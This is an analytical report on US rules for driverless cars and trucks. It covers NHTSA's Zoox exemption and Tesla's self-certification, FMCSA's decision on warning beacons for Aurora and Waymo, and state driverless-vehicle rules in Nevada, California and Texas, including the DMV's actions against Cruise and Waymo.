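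The deadline would have depended on when an application counted as "complete". If the limit had run from the day Zoox filed, NHTSA would have met it with 22 days to spare. But Zoox was still answering the agency's questions in January 2026, and confidential appendices reached the public file in March. If the application became complete only then, the deadline would have fallen in early 2027. The bill did not say how often NHTSA could call an application incomplete, so if the agency wanted more time, it could have sent the applicant a list of missing items in the eleventh month.

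The drafters also did not specify what terms a default approval would carry. NHTSA's control over Zoox depends almost entirely on the terms it wrote, such as crash reports, remote operators in the US and the Operational Authorizations. An approval that took effect because the agency missed its deadline would presumably carry no such terms, and the agency would not have made the public-interest finding. The bill's higher limits make this worse. Current law lets Zoox deploy up to 5,000 cars over two years. The bill would have allowed an applicant up to 450,000 over five, and a missed deadline could have admitted all of them.

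NHTSA would have had a year to publish guidance on how a company could prove equal safety, but the time limit for deciding applications would have applied from the start. The agency would have had to decide an application filed on the first day by the same date the guidance was due.

### A safety-case rule by September 2027

H.R. 7390 would make most exemptions unnecessary. It would forbid NHTSA's standards from requiring manual controls in a car built only for automated driving, provided that a passenger can order the car to stop safely and can then get out. A maker could not sell an automated vehicle without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system is designed for, the hazard analysis, and the maker's own criteria for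 acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles, school buses and the limits of its operating conditions.

The statute itself would require the maker to have a safety case. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a final rule, and if it missed the date it would have to send two congressional committees a report explaining why. The statutory requirement is a sensible default, because a late rule would neither ban the cars nor admit them without conditions. But it is weaker in practice than it looks, because the maker would write and judge its own safety case, and NHTSA would see it only on request.

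The bill sets its deadlines as fixed calendar dates instead of counting from the day it becomes law. The deadline for a rule creating a national store of crash data, September 30, 2026, has already passed. The safety-case rule is due by September 2027, about ten months from now, which is well under the usual time from proposal to final rule alone. Unless Congress moves both dates, NHTSA would be in violation as soon as the bill became law. The crash-data section is still worth keeping because it would make companies report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would fill the gap that the insurers' institute complained about.

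H.R. 7390 would also open the FAST Act exception to any maker of automated driving systems, regardless of what it was selling in 2015. NHTSA could then allow limited commercial service, including carrying paying passengers, as part of a test. The limits are meant to keep companies from deploying vehicles under the label of testing.

### Why Zoox got an answer without a deadline

NHTSA decided the Zoox petition in about a third of the time GM waited before giving up on its own, though no statute required the agency to move faster. The obvious explanation is politics. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles that made commercial deployment one of the agency's priorities. As part of the framework, NHTSA opened its demonstration programme to vehicles built in the US. In June the agency promised to streamline Part 555. Its chief counsel said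 companies could expect "speedy review" under the demonstration programme, according to Just Auto, and Zoox received permission under the programme within about two months.

However, a supportive administration cannot be the whole explanation, because GM's first petition was pending for almost three years, entirely under the first Trump administration, which also wanted to speed up exemptions.

NHTSA's prior work on the vehicle probably mattered more than it seems. By August 2025 the agency had investigated it for years, inspected two examples and told Zoox where it fell short. Both sides knew which requirements were in dispute, an advantage a new petitioner would not have.

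The agency had also begun to change the standards, which made an exemption harder to refuse. The table shows where the changes to each of the eight standards stood when the agency announced Zoox's exemption on July 30, 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Amendment for cars without human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 104 | Windscreen wipers | Proposed in March 2026 |
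| 135 | Brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 108 | Lamps | Planned |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| 201 | Interior impact | Planned |
| 208 | Crash protection | Planned |
| 205 | Glazing | Not on the agency's list |

NHTSA had already proposed that a car without human controls needs neither wipers nor a brake pedal, so requiring them of Zoox would have been inconsistent. The brake proposal keeps the existing stopping distances and, like the Zoox decision, treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question.

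NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the announcement of the grant, says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the amendments are complete. A car like Zoox's may still need one while glazing is missing from the list of amendments. The agency also promised simpler Part 555 guidance that day, too late to help Zoox.

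Four petitions are too few to separate these causes, but all of the causes depended on choices by officials. A later administration could leave petitions waiting again, and Zoox will have to renew or replace its exemption by the end of July 2028. Robomart's petition for an exemption for a low-speed driverless vehicle is a better test of the new pace. NHTSA has no investigation file on Robomart like the one it had on Zoox, and it was still making its initial evaluation of the petition in July 2026.

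### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla did not petition for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It instead told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and the agency opened an investigation the same day. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Investigators will examine the data Tesla relied on and how far its certification depended on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car.

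Tesla's argument looks like the one that Zoox made in 2022 and NHTSA rejected, although Tesla may have a better version of it. The public cannot tell whether it does. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the reply contained no information.

Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Zoox, which asked for permission and got it, with Tesla, which certified its own car and was then investigated. Self-certifying still had commercial advantages over petitioning. Zoox had to offer its rides free until NHTSA decided, while Tesla could start commercial service at once, with no yearly cap, no expiry date and none of Zoox's special conditions. Tesla will keep those advantages unless the agency rules against it. In Zoox's case, NHTSA took until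 December 2024 to report on a certification made in 2022.

The interim rule that NHTSA announced alongside the Zoox grant may further encourage makers to certify their cars instead of first seeking an exemption. It lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles built before the grant. This is fair to a company with finished cars in a warehouse, but it also means that a maker that certifies first and then loses the argument over whether its cars comply could still ask for an exemption for those already on the road.

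A deadline for decisions would do little about this, since Tesla chose to certify five weeks after Zoox had shown that a petition could succeed within a year. The cap and the conditions are more likely than the wait to have deterred Tesla. An exemption for 2,500 vehicles would not meet the needs of a firm planning to build tens of thousands of robotaxis.

### The dispute over a decision limit

According to Covington, manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as a roadblock. Their complaint is mainly about planning. A purpose-built car needs its own factory line, and a company must commit the money for it long before knowing whether it may use the car. A company refused after a year could redesign the car or drop it, but waiting almost three years for an answer ties up its engineers and investors. Slow, case-by-case decisions also favour the first company to be approved, which is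 the point of the title of Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that opposed the 2017 bills, has argued that NHTSA should write standards for automated driving before it exempts large fleets from existing standards. That argument has grown stronger as the proposed caps have risen. NHTSA has only just begun to fund a three-year, $5 million project with a standards body to gather data for the first performance standards, and the project will outlast the Zoox exemption. Until it produces results, NHTSA's equal-safety findings will rest on good evidence about equipment such as brakes but very little about how well the vehicles drive themselves.

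Under a one-year limit with deemed approval, GM's second petition, for the Origin, would have been approved in February 2023, eight months before the San Francisco accident, unless NHTSA had decided on it by then. Under the 2026 cap, GM could then have built up to 90,000 Origins a year. The accident involved a different vehicle, but much of what went wrong concerned how Cruise's software and staff responded after the impact, and the Origin would also have relied on Cruise. But a firm date might have made NHTSA ask hard questions about Cruise's driving system in 2022, when it was taking very little public action on the petition.

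Congress could set a deadline without making approval automatic when NHTSA misses it, and most objections are to the automatic approval. It could require an answer within a year and let applicants go to court if none came, as generic drug makers can. It could also let a petition take effect for a few hundred cars if NHTSA missed the deadline, with standard reporting terms written into the law, and require an actual decision for larger numbers. Either option would give companies most of the certainty they ask for, but wouldn't help much if NHTSA lacks the engineers to judge the petitions, because a small staff can meet a deadline by refusing everyone.

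## Driverless trucks and the US time limit on exemption decisions

Truck exemptions already have a decision limit like the one House members proposed for cars in February 2026. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates how companies operate commercial trucks and buses, has 180 days to answer a request. When Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora requested an exemption that mattered to the whole driverless-truck industry, FMCSA took at least 21 months and then refused. NHTSA, which had no time limit, answered Zoox's request in about half that time.

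### What the statute requires

Under section 31315(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation "shall grant or deny" an exemption request after reviewing its safety implications, and "in no case later than 180 days after the filing date". The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) decides on the Secretary's behalf. It has to publish the request, take comments and give reasons for its answer. It may grant an exemption only if the result would probably be at least as safe as following the ordinary rule. An exemption can last up to five years, and the holder can apply to renew it.

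Congress attached no consequence to a late answer, although the words "in no case" seem to rule out extensions. An unanswered request does not count as granted, so the company must follow the ordinary rule while it waits. It can sue over the delay, but the D.C. Circuit treats a missed deadline as only one of several factors. If FMCSA denies the request, the agency may let the company reapply with a better application.

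The agency's regulation is less strict than the statute. According to FMCSA's *How long will it take the agency to respond to my application* (1998), the agency "will attempt" to decide within 180 days. If the applicant left out details that FMCSA needs for a meaningful request for comments, the 180 days run from the day the agency receives them. A regulation cannot loosen a statute, but the wording suggests that FMCSA has long treated the limit as a target.

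### Why a stopped truck needs a person

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers. Within ten minutes, the driver must set out warning devices at fixed distances in front of and behind the truck. These can be three reflective triangles, at least six fusees (burning sticks that give off a bright light) or three liquid-burning flares. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must place them where approaching traffic will see them in time. A driverless truck with nobody on board has no one to take these steps.

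Waymo and Aurora wanted to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead, mounted above the side mirrors and facing both ways. They asked for a five-year exemption from the rules on the type and placement of warning devices, and from the rule that a truck's outside lamps must burn steadily. The exemption would have covered trucks with Level 4 automated driving systems, which drive without human help but only under the conditions their makers designed them for. It would have extended to "similarly situated companies", meaning any other operator of such trucks.

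The triangle rule made driverless trucking more expensive but did not forbid it outright. The applicants told FMCSA that the alternatives to an exemption were needlessly costly. After FMCSA refused the exemption, Aurora wrote that it could still comply with the existing rules when it launched its driverless trucks in April 2025. Future Transport News reposted the statement as *Bringing roadside warning devices into the 21st century*.

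### At least 16 months late

The companies applied in early 2023, and FMCSA (2023) published their request on March 3. Counting from that day, which favours the agency because the companies had already filed, the limit expired on August 30, 2023. The regulation's allowance for missing details hardly helps FMCSA, since it would not have asked for comments on a request it considered too incomplete for comment. The agency announced its refusal on December 26, 2024, 484 days after the limit. If the companies had filed on January 1, 2023, the refusal would have been about 18 months late.

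Very little happened in public during that time. FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The American Trucking Associations, several truck makers and the National Fraternal Order of Police supported it. Opponents included transport unions, towing companies and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who drive their own vehicles. The applicants answered the critics in a two-and-a-half-page response dated April 19, 2023. Aurora later complained of "two years of silent review".

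### Two tests of visibility

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test the beacons on a closed track. Researchers had 48 people drive past a stopped truck, half by day and half at night. The truck stood on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers recorded whether drivers noticed the truck, recognised it and responded properly.

Aurora ran its test on Interstate 45 in Texas, where passing motorists did not know about it. A truck stood on the right shoulder, and its sensors tracked more than 7,000 passing vehicles to see whether drivers reacted, at what distance, and whether they moved over. Aurora used beacons for eight minutes and triangles for the next eight, on a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and past the crest of a hill, by day and by night. It reported that similar shares of motorists reacted to each device,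 at similar distances.

In its notice of refusal, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), FMCSA found many faults with both tests. The most serious is that nobody tested a stopped truck with only its hazard flashers on. Motorists may have been reacting to a large truck on the shoulder, and the Aurora result would look much the same even if the beacons added nothing.

FMCSA was also right about curves. Triangles stand behind the truck, while the beacons are ahead of the trailer, so an approaching driver has to see a beacon from farther away to get the same warning. This makes little difference on a straight road, because a car travelling at 75 miles per hour covers 100 feet in less than a second. Around a blind bend, however, a triangle placed well back may be the only warning the driver gets. Neither company showed that its curves were sharp enough to test this, and FMCSA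 noted that one of Aurora's had a speed limit of 75 miles per hour, which suggests a gentle curve.

FMCSA gave too much weight to small numbers in some of its other criticisms. On the Waymo track, nine of 12 daytime drivers detected and recognised the truck after the curve when it used beacons, against all 12 when it used triangles, and FMCSA concluded that the beacons had performed "significantly worse". But if the two devices were equally visible and three drivers were going to miss the truck anyway, all three would be in the beacon group about one time in nine. FMCSA also stressed that a smaller share of motorists responded to Aurora's beacons than to triangles in five of the eight situations. If the devices were equally good, the beacons would still do worse in at least five of eight situations more than a third of the time.

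The law required the applicants to prove equal safety, so the weakness of these numbers did not help them. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in all. Waymo's participants gave mixed answers. The researchers reported a preference for beacons, but eight of the ten people who said which device was better for signalling a stopped truck chose triangles.

FMCSA also pointed out that people had switched on the lights in both tests. Neither company had shown that a truck driving itself would pull over and turn on its beacons promptly.

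### Reasons for refusing, and for waiting

FMCSA objected to more than the tests. The applicants had asked to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which would have let each operator decide whether its lights qualified. They had not said how many trucks would use the exemption, even in their own fleets. The agency wrote that it grants industry-wide exemptions only on a very limited basis, and invited a narrower application for named companies in particular places.

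These are safety reasons, and an agency that refused to act before it had a general rule would have had little cause to suggest a better application. FMCSA did show some signs of reluctance, though. It noted that it was already working on a rule for operating trucks with automated driving systems, and a group of transport unions had argued that the companies should have petitioned for a rule change. FMCSA also sought comments on its own study of warning devices, according to Land Line, OOIDA's magazine. The law requires FMCSA to attach terms to every exemption, so it could have granted a smaller version of the request in 2024 and filled the gaps with its own conditions.

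None of this explains the wait, because FMCSA already had the studies, the vague definition of the beacons and the nationwide scope in front of it when it asked for comments in March 2023. It could have refused on nearly every ground in the notice by that August, and Aurora could then have started a better application 16 months sooner. The time limit was useful even though the answer was no, because an early refusal with reasons would have shown the companies what evidence to collect.

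### From refusal to exemption

Aurora sued in the D.C. Circuit on January 10, 2025, according to CDLLife's *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles*. The suit challenged the refusal. A suit over the missed time limit could at best have forced the agency to decide, which it had already done. Aurora argued that the decision would hold back its industry "for no valid or lawful reason", Land Line reported. In *Standing up for safety*, its reply to the refusal, Aurora said it looked forward to working with transportation leaders in the incoming Trump administration.

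Nine months later, on October 9, 2025, the Department of Transportation let Aurora use the beacons, giving the company most of what it wanted. Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it would drop the suit, and no court decided whether the refusal was lawful.

The permission was a waiver, which the same section of the law lets FMCSA grant for up to three months without public comment. The original waiver ran from October 10, 2025 to January 9, 2026 (FMCSA, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2025). The agency renewed it in January, April and July 2026, with the last renewal running to October 9 (FMCSA, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2026). Under its terms, FMCSA would reissue the waiver every three months unless Aurora broke the conditions or gave a specified kind of notice, or the agency found a safety problem.

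This arrangement worked rather like deemed approval, since the permission continued by default. It also stretched the statute, because Congress reserved these waivers for "unique events", and daily freight hauling is not one. The waiver did have conditions, and in its April renewal letter FMCSA (2026) explained how they addressed the objections it had raised in 2024.

Aurora asked for a five-year exemption in 2026. FMCSA published the request on April 15 in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) and took comments until May 15. Aurora reported a fleet of 109 trucks and said that 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles under the original waiver, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* (2026). The mileage is weak evidence about the beacons, which matter only when a truck has stopped. A count of roadside stops, and of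 any crashes or near misses during them, would have been better.

OOIDA opposed the request and wanted regulators to wait until the companies had perfected the technology, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). Congress set a lower standard, requiring only that the exemption would probably be as safe as the rule. OOIDA's members also compete with driverless trucks. Its narrower complaint, that Aurora's evidence covered too few kinds of weather, light, traffic and road, was much like FMCSA's in 2024.

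The exemption FMCSA granted runs from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031. The table compares the agency's 2024 objections with the terms reported in Cruz (2026), *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*.

| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | Its answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vague description of the lights | Set mounting points and brightness, flashing amber to front and rear |
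| No evidence on electrical failure | Redundant power sources |
| No proof that a self-driving truck would switch the lights on in time | Lights on as soon as possible, within five minutes at most |
| Unknown operators | Other companies must notify FMCSA in writing and show that they meet the conditions |
| Nationwide use on evidence from one track and one highway | Use only within each truck's validated operating area |
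| Too little monitoring | Annual reports, and notice within five days of certain crashes |
| Doubts about visibility on curves and hills and behind tall trailers | FMCSA accepted Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new controls |

The operators also may not carry passengers or hazardous materials under the exemption. FMCSA could have written most of these conditions in 2023, and other companies can still use the exemption, which was one of the agency's main objections to the earlier request. The last row is the weak point, because commenters raised the same doubts about curves, hills and trailers again in 2026 and none of the reported conditions deals with them directly. The crash reports may show whether the doubts were justified, but only after the trucks have been stopping on such roads for some time.

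Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision. The decision probably also missed the 180-day limit. FMCSA would have met the limit only if Aurora had filed on or after April 10, five days before the agency published the request. But the delay was at most a little over three months, and it did Aurora almost no harm because its trucks kept running under the waiver.

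### The BUILD America 250 Act

The exemption settles how a stopped truck warns other drivers, but the US still has no federal standard for how well a driverless truck must drive. A Department of Transportation strategy outlines plans for driverless-truck regulations, federal safety standards and freight corridors across state lines (Lockridge, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, September 2026). The department set those plans itself and can change them.

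The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would replace that discretion with a two-year deadline for issuing a performance standard for autonomous trucks. To meet the standard, a company would need a safety case showing that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

Finishing a rule in two years would be tight but possible. If the step from proposal to final rule took the usual time, FMCSA would have four to eight months to write the proposal and get it through White House review. It would have a head start, because it was already working on a rule for driverless trucks in 2024. But the draft would have to settle harder questions than the ones about beacons, which took more than three and a half years to resolve.

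The comparison with a human driver is the hardest of them. An average that includes tired and drunk drivers is easier to beat than an alert professional with a clean record, and the regulator would have to choose one of these or something in between. It would also have to decide what counts as proof. Fatal truck crashes are so rare per mile that 500,000 miles without one would show very little, so a company would have to rely on simulations, test-track results and less serious incidents, and argue that these predict serious crashes. Even so, a benchmark set by the regulator is stricter than the SELF DRIVE Act's approach to cars, which would let each maker set its own.

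The full House had not voted on the bill by early November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again. If it passes in time, the standard would be due around the end of 2028, almost three years before the beacon exemption expires.

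## Driverless-car rules required by law in Nevada, California and Texas

No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so the states decide which driverless cars may use their roads. Nevada in 2011, California in 2012 and Texas in 2025 each passed a law requiring the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules. The Nevada and Texas DMVs met their deadlines. California's rules for public use came more than three years late, but its DMV has since taken action under them against both Cruise and Waymo.

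| | Nevada (AB 511) | California (SB 1298) | Texas (SB 2807) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for the rules | March 1, 2012, when the driverless-car sections took effect | January 1, 2015 | December 1, 2025 |
| Time allowed | 8½ months | 27 months | 6 months from final passage |
| Rules adopted | February 15, 2012 | Testing, May 2014; public use, February 2018 | Order dated September 18, 2025 |
| Who vouches for the car | The maker or a licensed certifier | The maker, but the DMV must be satisfied that the car is safe | The operator or the maker |

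### Nevada

Nevada's governor approved AB 511 on June 16, 2011, according to the bill history in the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013) required the DMV to adopt rules "authorizing the operation of autonomous vehicles on highways", and the rules had to cover insurance, testing in specified areas and minimum safety standards. The legislature let the department decide what those standards should be.

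The DMV issued a draft that October, as Stanford CIS's *Nevada Releases Draft Autonomous Driving Regulations* (2011) reported. Fifteen people attended the DMV's workshops in December. It held a public hearing on February 3, 2012, and adopted the rules 12 days later.

The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) required a company that wanted to test driverless cars to show that its cars had already driven 10,000 miles in autonomous mode. The company also had to demonstrate the technology to the DMV, post a bond of $1 million to $3 million, and keep two trained people in each car.

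The conditions for selling a car to the public were looser. The maker, or a certification firm licensed by the DMV, had to certify that the car could obey traffic law and that it had an off switch, a warning for system failures, and a recorder that kept the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a crash. If the certificate stated that the car could drive with nobody inside, its owner could send it out empty. On paper, a maker could certify its own driverless car for Nevada's roads in 2012 without any government test.

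The DMV wrote that it had set no technical standards because it "does not have the qualifications to establish such requirements", and that it would put specific testing guidelines into its internal procedures later. Some carmakers had asked for more detailed test requirements.

The Nevada legislature changed course in 2017. According to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a new law let fully autonomous vehicles operate in the state if they could bring themselves to a safe stop after a failure. Under *NRS 482A.100* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2020), the DMV "may" adopt rules but may not add requirements, and no rule can take effect for at least 180 days. The department repealed one of its 2012 testing rules in March 2019 (Nevada Administrative Code, *Section 482A.150*). By then no manufacturer had put a car on sale that needed the certificate.

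Nevada met its deadline because the rules required so little of the DMV. The DMV permitted a great deal and checked almost none of it, whereas opponents of deadlines warn that a hurried agency will permit too little. Its leniency did no visible harm because no driverless cars were for sale.

### What California's law required

California's legislators borrowed from Nevada, including the 30-second recorder, but gave the DMV a harder job. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) required the DMV to write rules "as soon as practicable, but no later than January 1, 2015" on the $5 million of insurance or bond that a testing company must carry, and on how a maker could apply to put autonomous cars into ordinary use. The DMV had to judge whether the cars were safe to operate on public roads, and approve the application once it was satisfied that they were.

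SB 1298 contained several safeguards for cars with no driver:

- The DMV had to hold public hearings on any rule that covered them.
- It could impose extra requirements on an application, including a person in the driver's seat.
- It had to tell the legislature when it received such an application and when it approved one.
- An approval could not take effect until at least 180 days after the maker had applied.

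The last safeguard sets a minimum time for an answer and no maximum, which is the reverse of a decision limit. The DMV could also cap the number of autonomous cars on the road and write rules for suspending permits.

To avoid interrupting testing already under way, legislators let companies continue testing with a driver at the wheel and left existing practice alone until 120 days after the DMV adopted its rules. But a manufacturer needed an approved application before the public could use its vehicles, and the DMV could not approve one without rules. Late rules therefore delayed public use while having very little effect on companies that were testing.

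### Five versions in four years

The DMV adopted the testing rules separately on May 19, 2014, more than seven months before its deadline, and they took effect 120 days later. The rules, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, allowed cars to run in autonomous mode on public roads only for testing, with a trained driver in the seat. Companies had to report every collision within ten days and, once a year, how often the driver had taken over from the software.

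The rules for public use took much longer.

| Date | Version | Cars with no driver |
|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2015 | First draft for discussion | Excluded: a licensed driver must be in the car |
| September 30, 2016 | Revised draft | Allowed, with conditions |
| March 10, 2017 | Formal proposal | Allowed |
| October 11, 2017 | Revised proposal | Allowed |
| February 26, 2018 | Final rule approved, in force from April 2 | Allowed |

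The December 2015 draft was already almost a year late. It would have required a licensed driver who could take over and a test of each model by an independent organisation. Permits would have lasted three years, and makers could have leased the cars to the public but not sold them. The DMV reasoned that nobody yet had enough experience with driverless cars to judge their safety. Google, which had built a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals, objected strongly. So did advocates for blind and disabled people, because a car that needs a licensed driver is no use to someone who cannot get a licence.

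In February 2016 NHTSA told Google that, for some federal standards, it would treat the driving software as the driver. That September NHTSA published voluntary guidelines for automated driving, which gave the California DMV a ready-made list of safety topics to draw on in its revised draft. Other states were also competing for the companies. In December 2016 Uber moved its test cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. By late 2017, Stinnesbeck counted 21 states with laws on autonomous vehicles and five whose governors had issued executive orders, and Congress was considering bills that would have limited what states could regulate.

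It is hard to say how much of the change came from better knowledge and how much from pressure. The federal guidelines were a gain, but they called for companies to describe their safety work without setting a minimum standard to meet. No company had yet run a driverless service long enough to produce the experience the DMV had said was missing.

Unlike the 2015 draft, the final rule admitted cars with no driver, but it dropped the independent test and relied on the maker's own certification. The legislature had meanwhile repealed two of its safeguards, the notices to the legislature and the 180-day wait, in one of three bills that Stinnesbeck describes as loosening the application process and extending testing. The DMV had not yet approved any car for public use, so neither safeguard ever applied to one.

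The DMV completed the formal stage of the rulemaking in just under a year, possibly because California's general rulemaking law requires an agency to issue a new formal notice and start again if it does not finish within a year of the first. The deadline in SB 1298, which the DMV missed, carried no penalty.

The delay seems to have done companies little harm. Waymo received the first permit to test without a driver in October 2018, and the delivery company Nuro the first permit for public use in December 2020, more than two and a half years after the rules took effect. If the DMV had finished on time, it would probably have adopted something like its 2015 draft and then needed a second rule before anyone could run a robotaxi. The FAA regulated small drones in steps like this, starting with flights that a person watches.

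### Texas

Companies had been free to run driverless vehicles in Texas for years, and state agencies could not regulate them. Aurora's driverless trucks were already on Texas highways when the legislature passed SB 2807 in May 2025. The law required companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver to get state authorisation. Under the distinction drawn for the drone laws, its deadline was a date to protect.

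The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* set a deadline of December 1, 2025 for the Texas DMV's board to adopt the application rules and for the Public Safety Commission to adopt a rule on the plans that companies give to police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Nobody had to comply until 90 days after the rules took effect, so if the two bodies had been late, companies would have kept operating without an authorisation.

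The Texas DMV proposed its rules on July 25 and adopted them in an order dated September 18, *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), about ten weeks before the statutory deadline. That deadline applied only to adopting the rules. The DMV delayed their effective date until February 27, 2026, and authorisation became compulsory 90 days later, on May 28, almost six months after the deadline.

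The Texas DMV adopted its rule quickly because the legislature had already written most of it. An applicant states that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can stop safely if the system fails, carry a recorder, meet federal standards, and are registered and insured. It also certifies that it has given the state its plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the DMV "shall approve" it. According to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation is free and does not expire.

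Only nine people and organisations commented on the proposal. Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history, and the DMV replied that the law did not allow it to ask for that. Austin asked for training for local emergency crews and a 24-hour contact number, and an individual wanted driverless cars to pass a driving test. The DMV also rejected these requests as outside its powers. It made only one change in response to a comment, also from Austin, clarifying that a company must report each vehicle it adds to its fleet.

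Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin show how little Texas checks. To meet the state's condition on federal standards, Tesla only had to declare in writing that the driving system complied, though NHTSA is still investigating whether the car complies.

Texas also made it slow to take away an authorisation. To act on a safety problem, the DMV must find that a vehicle is unsafe and has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must then notify the company and give it a reasonable time to fix the fault. If the company does not fix it, the DMV issues a decision. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and the DMV has ten more to finish it. A suspension or restriction takes effect only after these steps.

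The company can then ask for a hearing, which the state's hearings office must hold within 60 days of the DMV's final determination. The DMV's web page instead counts the 60 days from the DMV's request for the hearing, which can come up to 20 days after the determination. If the office misses the deadline, the company automatically gets its authorisation back. This works like deemed approval, except that it applies to a vehicle the DMV has already found dangerous.

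### The suspension of Cruise

California's permit system was first seriously tested in 2023. By then the DMV was issuing separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, while the state's Public Utilities Commission decided which companies could charge passengers. On August 10 the commission let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

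A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in an accident on October 2. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use, effective immediately. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

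The DMV's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits is the best evidence that the 2018 rules were worth having. The DMV acted within 22 days, without waiting for a court or NHTSA, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service. The DMV left in place Cruise's permit to test with a driver.

The case also exposed a weakness in the DMV's oversight, which relied on the company that had caused a crash for much of the information about it. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company later paid federal penalties for the omission. An independent test of the kind the DMV dropped from its 2015 draft might not have caught the fault, because the car failed in an unusual situation, with a person trapped underneath it.

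The 2015 draft would have required a licensed driver in the car. The driver could not have prevented the first impact, which another car caused, but would probably have known that somebody was under the wheels and kept the car still. However, the DMV would very likely have replaced that requirement before 2023, so meeting the deadline probably would not have spared the pedestrian.

### Waymo barred from California's freeways

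In November 2026 the DMV used a narrower power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV imposed the ban on November 11, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

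Waymo replied that the incident on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV was concerned about a pattern of incidents. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen earlier drives into closed freeway work zones. It then resumed freeway rides, and the November incidents showed that the fix had not been enough.

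The order shows the advantage of having several permits. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that it applies to public use and driverless testing, so Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel and carry passengers on city streets. To resume driverless freeway trips, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision and SB 1298 sets no time limit, so Waymo could wait a long time even after it fixes the fault.

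Waymo also voluntarily stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). If it had refused to stop, the Texas DMV would have struggled to do in Austin what California did in six days. Before restricting anything, the department would have had to find that driving into a work zone was likely to cause serious injury, which is arguable, and then give Waymo time to correct the problem, which the company had already tried to do once.

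The DMV's record is mixed. It let Waymo return to the freeways after the May pause, and the public did not learn of the November order until November 17, six days after it took effect.

### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 271 million miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026.

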